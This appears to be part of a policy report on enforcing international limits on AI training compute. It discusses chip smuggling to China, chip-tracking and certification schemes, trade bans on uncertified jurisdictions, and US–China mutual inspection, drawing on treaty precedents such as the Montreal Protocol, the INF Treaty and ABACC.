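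Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling, though it is less precise. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

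Smuggling is a significant source of China's AI chips, though it may be small relative to Nvidia's sales. The 660,000 smuggled chips are about 3% of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world, and Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Prosecutors have reached only a small part of this trade. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $16 billion. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports a $2 billion smuggling allegation, which would be an eighth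 of that. Not all smugglers work through middlemen. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the likely routes, and found that Chinese universities were among the buyers.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which was legal in many cases before the November rule. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. US authorities are examining whether it also diverted chips to China, and the company says it complies with all export controls.

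The Megaspeed case also exposed a division within the US government. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, did not. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule themselves, as the Commerce Department's export control bureau acknowledged when it released the text (BIS, 2026). Even if one country dominates an agreement on chip exports, the members may have trouble deciding which buyers to refuse, because that country's own agencies may disagree.

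China's own chip production is growing but does not yet meet demand. Chinese makers supplied 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55% from about 95% in 2022, according to Mills. The supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory probably limits output in 2026 more than the supply of processors does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two other obstacles. Controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of mass production, and the software for Chinese chips has many bugs and poor documentation.

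How much this smuggling would weaken an AI limit depends on the limit's compute threshold. 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips is 29 times that number, so a small fraction of them would be enough to break a ban at 10²⁵. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would require all 660,000 chips in the median estimate for 44 days.

China as a whole has more compute than any smuggler. If 660,000 chips are a third of its compute, it has about 2 million H100-equivalents. If somebody could connect them, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks. Four years of export controls have not kept China below any of the thresholds in the treaty proposals. The controls might work better against a country with less money and fewer trading partners, but nobody has tried them on such a country at this scale.

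### Chips for Peace

Two proposals would use the same controls for safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, offer other countries a package of three commitments.

Members would first regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) at home under common safety standards. They would monitor the largest users of cloud compute to find the developers the standards cover. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the rest, for example through subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash. Finally, members would prevent non-members from acquiring high-risk systems by coordinating export controls on chips, and possibly on cloud services, and by requiring developers to protect their models against theft.

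Each commitment is meant to make the others acceptable. A government that gives up some AI development gets benefits in return, and with export controls it has assurance that an outsider will not overtake it. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

The central organisation would need little power. O'Keefe considers direct international regulation of national AI industries out of reach, so the organisation would publish standards and governments would write them into their own laws. Its experts would inspect or evaluate members' compliance, and members would review each other, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The most influential members would also use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. For enforcement, the plan relies on reporting, inspection and supply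 denial.

If members share benefits, a state could join, collect its share and leave. O'Keefe recognises this risk but does not resolve it. Sharing remote access to a model is safer than sharing chips or a copy of the model, because the organisation could end access as soon as a member defected.

The plan also assumes that private companies do most of the development and that governments regulate them in good faith. Governments would be less willing to restrain their own military projects and might be lenient with a national champion. O'Keefe does not know whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost.

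### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement gives more weight to verification. An International AI Agency would certify countries that regulate frontier AI adequately, and members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to uncertified countries. A country that later complied could regain access.

Belfield would build the system in four phases. In the first, each advanced chip would receive a unique identity number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. In the second phase, members would add a chain of custody, so that the last registered holder of a missing chip is responsible for it, and auditors would check chips at random. In the third phase, members would require security features on the chips. They would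 refuse exports to uncertified countries only in the last phase.

Auditors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample of those registered. Suppose that 10,000 of 20 million registered chips are missing, or one in 2,000. If auditors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 6,000 checks. This assumes that auditors can visit every location listed in the registry and that nobody can present the same chip twice. Investigators would know which holder to question about a missing chip, though a few missing chips would not prove that a hidden data centre exists, since some chips fail or get lost.

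One proposed chip feature would verify location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. Resale to a distant country would be much easier to detect this way than through paper records, provided that nobody can extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else.

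Smuggling is the main reason to start with tracking, because countries that can obtain chips without certification have less reason to seek it. In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that diversion was relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimate is much higher. But tracking would not help with chips that are already missing, and a registry started now would not cover most of those in China.

### Whose interests a chip club would serve

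A common objection is that a club that depends on one supplier will serve that supplier's interests. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) describes Pax Silica as an exclusive circle that blockades the AI supply chain. The newspaper is Chinese and hardly neutral, but statements by American officials support its case. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of China's chip industry, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that he wants American-led systems to become "the global default".

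American decisions also fit the objection. The November rule exempts US companies that operate data centres in the five listed countries, while their foreign competitors need licences. The sale of H200s is a clearer case, because a 25% fee does not make a chip safer. CNAS thought the cap would allow 900,000 chips, which would have increased China's compute by almost half, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to that point.

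Belfield replies that the controls will exist in any case, so the choice is whether they offer excluded countries a way back. This is a good argument for adding a safety condition. But it depends on American policy being stable, and in less than two years the United States has abandoned a worldwide rule, approved sales to China and tightened its controls again. A government deciding whether to accept inspections would want some assurance that it will still receive chips five years later.

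One advantage of a self-interested leader is that nobody has to persuade it to pay for enforcement. This helps only while the leader's interests match the purpose of the limit. A cap on training would restrict American companies first, so the United States would have to enforce it against its own industry.

O'Keefe expects allies to want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members. For example, several chip-making governments could have to consent to any exception. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control chokepoints in chip production, so they would have real leverage if they acted together. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so they seem unlikely to withhold chips from it.

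The effect on Chinese substitutes is harder to judge. Some of the fall in Nvidia's market share was inevitable once the United States banned its best products, so the fall doesn't by itself show that controls help its rivals. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The scale of smuggling supports this, because buyers would have little reason to take the risk if domestic chips were just as good.

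Controls on chips also encourage substitution more than controls on chipmaking machines do. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy more from Huawei, which gains revenue and customers who help improve its software. Huawei's suppliers struggle to meet that demand if they cannot buy advanced machines. To enforce a limit without encouraging a rival industry, a club would therefore do better to withhold the machines and keep supplying compute under supervision. Renting out compute would be better than exporting chips, because the operator could observe how customers used it. The November rule allows this, since it requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies but does not ban them. Officials could make compliance with an AI limit a condition of the licence.

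## Certifying jurisdictions and restricting trade with the rest

Refusing to sell chips to a state has little effect if the state already owns enough of them, but it may still want to sell its own products abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes using access to foreign markets as leverage. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions that regulate AI properly, and members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

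### From certificate to import ban

The organisation would certify governments, not companies or individual projects. To qualify, a government would write international standards into its own law. In Trager and colleagues' version, the government would license AI developers, large data centres (for example, those with more than 1,000 advanced chips) and the most capable models (for example, those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP). Developers would describe a training run to the national regulator before starting it, and data centre operators would turn away unlicensed customers. The standards could equally require governments to prohibit training runs above a threshold, in which case certification would enforce an AI limit.

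Auditors would check whether a country's laws match the standards and whether its government can enforce them. A small state without technical staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though the state would still impose any penalties. States with leading developers would do their own monitoring, because foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets. That makes the scheme easier for those states to accept but also weaker. Auditors who examine a regulator can find out that it is incompetent, but they are much less likely to find a project that the regulator is helping to hide.

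A state would keep its certificate only while it met the standards. If it lost the certificate, members would stop importing its AI products and goods whose supply chains use its AI, and they could stop selling it chips. No international body would have to order this, because each member's own law would require it.

Members might still be tempted to keep trading and leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to organise to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out. However, a few large markets could make the system collapse by leaving, since the remaining members would have to choose between trading with them and staying certified.

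### Audits in aviation, shipping and finance

The proposal copies three existing systems in which an international body audits governments and others act on the results.

| Field | Auditing body | What it examines | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How a government supervises its airlines and airports | National regulators, which can ban the country's airlines |
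| Shipping | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a government applies the IMO's rules | Ports, which can detain ships or turn them away |
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A country's laws and how well they work | Banks and financial regulators, which treat listed countries as risky |
| AI (proposed) | International AI Organization | AI licensing laws and the capacity to enforce them | Customs and trade authorities, which refuse AI products |

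The aviation system shows how much a weak central body can achieve if large markets use its standards. ICAO cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether countries meet ICAO standards, and it can keep airlines from countries that fail out of the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. Governments can also get help to regain their standing. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

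According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, but better aircraft must account for much of the decline.

AI is harder to intercept than a plane or a ship, which has a known nationality and has to arrive somewhere officials can stop it. AI can reach a foreign customer through a network connection, or inside the design of a product that looks like any other.

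### When an outsider gains by joining

The economist Scott Barrett studies self-enforcing treaties, which states join and comply with because doing so is in their own interest. His paper *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) argues that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. For example, if a treaty punishes members for violations but does not penalise outsiders, states can avoid punishment by staying out.

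The Kyoto Protocol on climate change relied on violators to carry out their own penalties. A country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But it could demand a generous new limit as a condition of joining the next agreement, or exceed the new limit too. Trade measures avoid this problem because other states impose them.

A simplified example shows how trade restrictions could work. Suppose there are 20 identical states. A state that complies with an AI limit loses 10 units of value, including the value of the AI development it gives up, and gains 3 units from the safety its own compliance adds. Other states' compliance also makes it safer, but it gets that benefit whether or not it complies. Without trade restrictions, complying therefore leaves a state 7 units worse off, so no state complies.

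Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each member's trade is worth 1 to an outsider. If there are *k* members, an outsider that joins pays 7 and regains trade worth *k*. It gains when

*k* > (10 − 3) / 1 = 7.

A state deciding whether to join is indifferent when the club has seven members and gains 1 when it has eight. A club of ten would therefore attract all the others. A state that then left would save 7 but lose trade worth 19, so nobody would leave, and members would never have to carry out their threat to restrict trade. But if three members left a club of ten before anyone else had joined, each of the remaining seven would have only six partners and would gain by leaving too.

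The example assumes that all states are the same size, that every member enforces the ban, that refusing trade costs members nothing and that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because retaliation is usually an outsider's best response.

Suppose instead that outsiders retaliate, so that a state that joins loses trade worth 1 with each remaining outsider. When there are *k* members, an outsider has 19 − *k* fellow outsiders and gains by joining only if *k* − 7 − (19 − *k*) is positive, which requires more than 13 members. The club of ten, which would have grown to 20 without retaliation, now dissolves. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation always puts the tipping point above half the number of other states. A government that thinks each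 of the others has an even chance of joining will therefore consider it safer to stay out.

### Getting past the tipping point

A treaty can be written to take effect only once enough states have signed for membership to benefit them. States then lose nothing by signing early, because they have no obligations until that point. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, reports that most international environmental agreements have such a clause.

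Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in an experiment with students in Germany. In groups of five, they repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a common good, and they could vote to make the gains from trade depend on contributing. (The instructions used neutral terms and mentioned neither trade nor public goods.) In one version, a single vote was enough to create the link, and all players could still choose not to contribute. In the other, the link took effect only if the votes reached the tipping point, and those who had voted for it had to contribute.

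The difference was greatest when trade was worth little compared with the cost of contributing. All 20 groups under the single-vote rule introduced the link at the first opportunity, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Under the binding rule, only 40% of groups introduced it at first, but 75% had done so by the last vote, and everyone in those groups contributed. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination failed under the single-vote rule, groups either kept failing or gave up the link.

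Students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, and real states differ from one another. Still, the result is a reason not to start with import bans by one or two enthusiastic countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might begin and expand later. That could work if the group included some of the largest markets, because the pressure on an outsider depends on how much trade it would lose, not on the number of members. The minimum membership for an AI treaty should therefore probably take into account members' share of world trade as well as their number.

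### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for such a threat. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty starting in 1990, and exports to those countries starting in 1993. It also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals.

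Two of the treaty's rules would be useful in an AI agreement. The first lets a non-party avoid the bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully and has submitted the data to show this, which is close to certification. The second treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical, even if it belongs to the treaty. In an AI agreement, the second rule would let members adopt a lower compute threshold without giving every state a veto. A state that rejected the new threshold would keep its old obligations but lose some of its trade.

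Barrett reports that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat alone changed other countries' behaviour. The threat was credible because members themselves stood to benefit from the restrictions. Without them, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and kept selling to their old customers, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also notes. A ban on AI imports would similarly benefit the states that imposed it. A developer that moved to a permissive jurisdiction would lose its customers in member states, and the ban would protect those states' companies from a competitor that ignored the limit.

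In other respects, though, the ozone problem was easier to solve. Substitutes for CFCs were available at modest cost, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. For most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs. By July 2007, rich countries had also paid about $2.3 billion into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, attribute the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. It is hard to know how much the trade threat would have achieved without these advantages. In the worked example, a payment of 4 to each state that joins would lower the tipping point from seven to three, so compensation can replace part of the threat. A state that gave up the most powerful AI would have only weaker, permitted systems as a substitute, which suggests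 the payment might have to be large.

### Tracing AI inside goods

The Montreal Protocol's drafters also considered banning products that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the members concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was "not feasible", and they never adopted one.

The import ban on goods whose supply chains use uncertified AI is of this second kind. If a carmaker used a forbidden model to design an engine, the engine would contain no trace of the model for a customs officer to find. Certifying jurisdictions makes the task somewhat easier, because officials need to know only where a model came from, not how its developer trained it. But they would still need to know the origin of the models that every subcontractor used. Auditors of sustainable timber solve a similar problem by following wood through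 a chain of certified firms, but software is much easier to copy than wood.

Banning the models themselves and services that run them would be more practical. Regulators could require large cloud companies and app stores to verify where a model came from, and a provider with many paying customers is difficult to hide. Developers could still evade the ban by copying a forbidden model's abilities into another model or by using the forbidden model privately. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls will have to develop further.

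Members could avoid tracing altogether by banning all goods from an uncertified country. Barrett observes that measures meant to coerce can be this blunt. But more severe threats tend to be less credible, because carrying them out does more harm to those who make them. A blunt ban may also start a trade war if outsiders consider the rules it enforces unfair.

### Whether trade law allows the bans

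Trager and colleagues argue that trade law permits such bans in principle, although members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not discriminate arbitrarily between each other's products. The main agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, and contain a separate exception for essential security interests. The rules on technical standards also favour measures based on international standards, which the new organisation could supply.

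A ban defended on safety grounds would probably have to pass a "necessity test". Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and they ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important aim, but the answers to the other questions depend on the ban's design. Banning AI models from uncertified jurisdictions has a plausible link to safety, while banning all their textiles would be much harder to defend. If officials could not trace the use of AI in goods, they would struggle to show that banning those goods achieved anything. A narrow ban is therefore easier to enforce and justify, but it takes less trade away from the uncertified jurisdiction.

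Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that environmental conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-parties, which offers some reassurance. Trade law is unlikely to be the main obstacle if most large economies support the ban. If they are divided, a legal dispute would add to an existing conflict.

### Small jurisdictions and great powers

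The threat works best against a state that depends on foreign markets and does not expect to build powerful AI itself. Suppose that complying costs such a state only 4, because it has few developers to restrain, and still returns 3. It then gains by joining as soon as there are two members, according to the formula for the case without retaliation. A single large market might be enough if its trade is worth several times as much as an average member's. A small country hoping to attract AI companies with lax rules would have to choose between those rules and access to the market, like a country whose airline wants to fly to New York.

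Trade restrictions are less likely to persuade a great power to join. If it values the AI development it would give up at 1,000, the figure used earlier for the gain from cheating, trade with all 19 other states is worth only 19 to it. Refusing to trade with a great power also hurts members more than refusing to trade with a small country, so they are more likely to abandon the restrictions, and its retaliation would do them more harm. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, and it never ratified the convention on hazardous waste despite that treaty's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

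Trade threats can move a great power when the stakes are smaller. The United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002 and kept them after losing a case at the WTO. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state both parties hoped to win in the 2004 election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Giving up protection for one industry was a smaller concession than giving up a technology that his government thought might decide the balance of power.

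Great powers also agree less about AI than about aviation. Trager and colleagues expect disputes over who would govern the organisation, and suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade those states to join, but would also give them influence over their own certification. A dissatisfied power could instead found a rival organisation. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, consider a single global institution for AI unrealistic and warn that states may create competing bodies that undermine existing ones. If two blocs each certified their own members, outsiders would still have plenty of trading partners.

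Import bans might still restrain private companies in a great power. Developers pay for chips partly with foreign revenue, and a company that expected to lose its customers in Europe and Asia might press its government to comply. A tax-funded military project has no foreign customers to lose. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI and leave military and intelligence systems to separate agreements, which they expect to be harder to reach. A government that regulated its companies strictly could therefore keep its certificate while its defence ministry trained a forbidden system.

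## Mutual inspection between the United States and China

Export controls and trade penalties have the least effect on the United States and China, the two states that matter most to an AI limit. These two could instead agree on a limit between themselves and inspect each other. They would need no international body and would share only two of the six enforcement powers, reporting and inspection. If one side cheated, the other would stop complying too. The prospect of a race might deter a state with years of work ahead of it, but a state a few weeks from finishing would lose little by cheating, so the arrangement depends on early detection.

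### What each side would have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into four parts. An inspected state has to show that its declared computing is what it claims to be, that its models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that it has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. The methods the paper examines cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so they don't apply to smaller users.

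### The procedure, step by step

Each state would begin by declaring its large data centres, the chips in each and the work they do. It would not have to hand over its models. The operator could give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The hash reveals almost nothing about the file, but the operator cannot later substitute another file for inspection, because its hash would differ.

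Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the list. At the largest sites they could stay permanently, to make sure nobody removed chips or rewired the machines.

Inspectors would use instruments to monitor what the chips do. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. Network taps copy the data that chips send each other, which helps identify training because it spreads one model over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Serving a finished model to customers usually takes much smaller groups of chips, with little traffic between the groups. But light traffic between data centres would not prove that nobody was training a large model across them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately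 assumes that such distributed training will become nearly as efficient as training in one place. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Checkers would also rerun samples of the declared work. Training makes many small adjustments to a model, and developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. A checker can start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared adjustments with the declared data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 segments of work between checkpoints and faked 10% of them. If the checker reruns *n* segments at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 29 segments, or 0.3% of the work. If the operator has faked only 1%, the checker needs 299 segments, or 3% of the work.

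Repeated runs of a computation rarely match exactly, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. An operator might also design data or code to pass the check while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list tests for such deception among unsolved research problems.

Reruns can confirm that declared work is real, but they can't rule out undeclared work. Suppose 10,000 H100s serve a permitted model to customers. The operator declares that the chips average 25% of their top speed, but they actually average 40%, and the operator uses the difference for a secret training run. Over 30 days, that run would use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, though less than half of a 10²⁵ threshold. Power meters would help, but an inefficient program can draw almost as much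 power as an efficient one. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each kind of work could run, which is another unsolved problem on the RAND list.

The chips could supply more precise evidence. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, it keeps data encrypted while processing them and can issue a signed statement of which code it ran. Many chips already have some version of these features, because they protect customers against hackers. But the features may not be secure against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Each side would also have to trust the other's suppliers, because Chinese inspectors would depend on chips designed by Nvidia and American inspectors on chips designed by Huawei.

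People can reveal violations that instruments miss. The agreement could protect and reward employees who report violations, let inspectors interview staff, and leave each side free to use its intelligence services. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 know, it falls to 18%. A government could reduce the chance of a report further by choosing loyal people and watching them.

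The last step is challenge inspection. If a whistleblower or a satellite image pointed to an undeclared site, the other side could demand to see it at short notice.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. A fully developed layer could verify compliance on its own, so using several would give inspectors a backup if one failed.

| Layer | Readiness | Main obstacle |
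|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions are common; versions that rivals could trust need development | Untrusted suppliers, and old chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Need development, though some could fit existing chips | Software must recognise the work from its traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | Need development, though they could fit existing chips | Faked reruns and uncertain estimates of efficiency |
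| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | A violation may involve few people, all loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each layer independently caught half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. The chance of detection would be 98%, just above the 97% needed to deter the government in the earlier example that valued success at 1,000. The three layers that rely on people would detect only 88% of violations by themselves. Real layers would be less independent, since a project staffed entirely by loyal officers could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

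Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive data without revealing it.

Neither group claims that the complete system works yet. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed now would have to rely mainly on people, visits and intelligence. That may be enough against a project with thousands of staff, but it gives much less assurance against a small team inside a large declared data centre.

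### Missile factories

American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The factory assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one stage of the SS-25 closely resembled part of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 Americans checked vehicles leaving the site that were large enough to carry a missile. They could measure the cargo and X-ray one section of the missile inside its container, but they could not enter the factory buildings.

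The arrangement survived a serious dispute in 1990, when the factory shipped three missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. The two governments then had to settle how inspectors would use the X-ray machine. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban continued. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, neither side had inspection rights that could have helped settle the matter, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

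Better technology helped make the treaty possible. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of agreements that governments could consider. It could therefore be worth paying to develop AI verification before anyone wants a treaty.

A data centre is harder to monitor from the gate than a missile factory, because missiles have to leave by road or rail but an AI model can be sent out over a cable or stay in the building. Inspectors would therefore have to put instruments inside the data centre, which is more than the Soviet Union accepted at its missile factory in Votkinsk.

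### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil, which had both enriched uranium in secret, created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. ABACC sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. It has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from nuclear organisations in the two countries. A commission with two members from each country oversees it, so neither country can outvote the other.

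ABACC shows that two rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive plants for decades through a very small institution. To protect trade secrets, Brazil hides the centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors, who mainly measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much computing a data centre does without looking at the model.

However, Argentina and Brazil had already stopped competing when they began inspecting each other. Their presidents had visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants in the late 1980s, and neither government still expected a bomb to decide their rivalry, so the inspections confirmed an existing political settlement. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so other governments do not have to rely on the two countries' assurances about each other. An American–Chinese agreement would start without a political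 settlement or outside inspectors, and third countries might doubt the two largest AI powers when they vouched for each other.

### An inspection right that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its parties the most far-reaching right to demand inspections of any major arms treaty. A party can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state must let inspectors in but may manage their access, for example by covering equipment or letting them see only a random selection of rooms.

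No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, even though several governments accused others of keeping or using chemical weapons. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the treaty's inspectors only to analyse samples from Britain. Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, it may reveal what their spies know, and the accused can answer with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accused also looks innocent.

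An unused right to request inspections may still deter some cheating, though its lack of use doesn't show how much. Routine visits have a better record because neither side has to accuse the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice visits a year to declared sites during its first three years, and both used them. An AI agreement could set a similar annual quota and extend it to some undeclared buildings, so that requesting a visit would not signal suspicion.

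The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would also be too slow for AI. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into an undeclared site, so access can take five days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would finish before then. The same run on 10,000 H100s would take 29 days, so inspectors could still interrupt it if someone reported it early enough.

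### Whether inspection would expose secrets

Mutual inspection would put each country's people and instruments close to its main rival's most valuable software. An inspector can't steal a missile's design just by looking at the missile, but anyone who copies an AI model's files has the model. The country with the better models would risk more. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between inspection and security the transparency–security tradeoff and consider it the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

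They propose a jointly checked data centre. An operator would send encrypted samples of its work there to be rerun, and inspectors would learn only whether the results matched, without seeing the model or its training data. Both countries would examine the hardware and software in advance and guard the building together. Baker and colleagues add that engineers from both sides should thoroughly vet the taps and sensors and restrict what they can do. The inspectors at Votkinsk and Resende were similarly limited to measuring what the rules required and little else.

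This reduces the problem to trusting one fairly small facility, which is progress. But nobody has built one that rival governments accept, and each side would worry that its own engineers had missed hidden defects in the hardware. Inspectors would also learn some things that encryption cannot conceal, such as where the largest data centres are and how many chips they hold.

For commercial data centres, the objection seems to be a reason to design inspections carefully and start gradually, but not to give up on them. It is much stronger for military data centres, because intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of chips for work that they would not show even to an ally. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. If a government refused to open its military data centres at all,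 inspection, like certification, could verify only a limit on civilian AI.

### Whether great powers give up weapons they cannot replace

The other objection is historical. In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear case of major powers limiting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty fits this pattern, since it banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges but let both countries keep long-range missiles and sea- and air-launched ones that could hit many of the same targets. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Advanced AI may have no such substitute, because the most capable system could improve every other weapon and perhaps design new ones.

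Supporters of a limit can reply that weaker, permitted AI would serve as a partial substitute. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, both militaries could keep all the systems they had trained with less compute and continue finding new uses for them. This reply is much weaker for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rule out any successor to systems that both countries already use.

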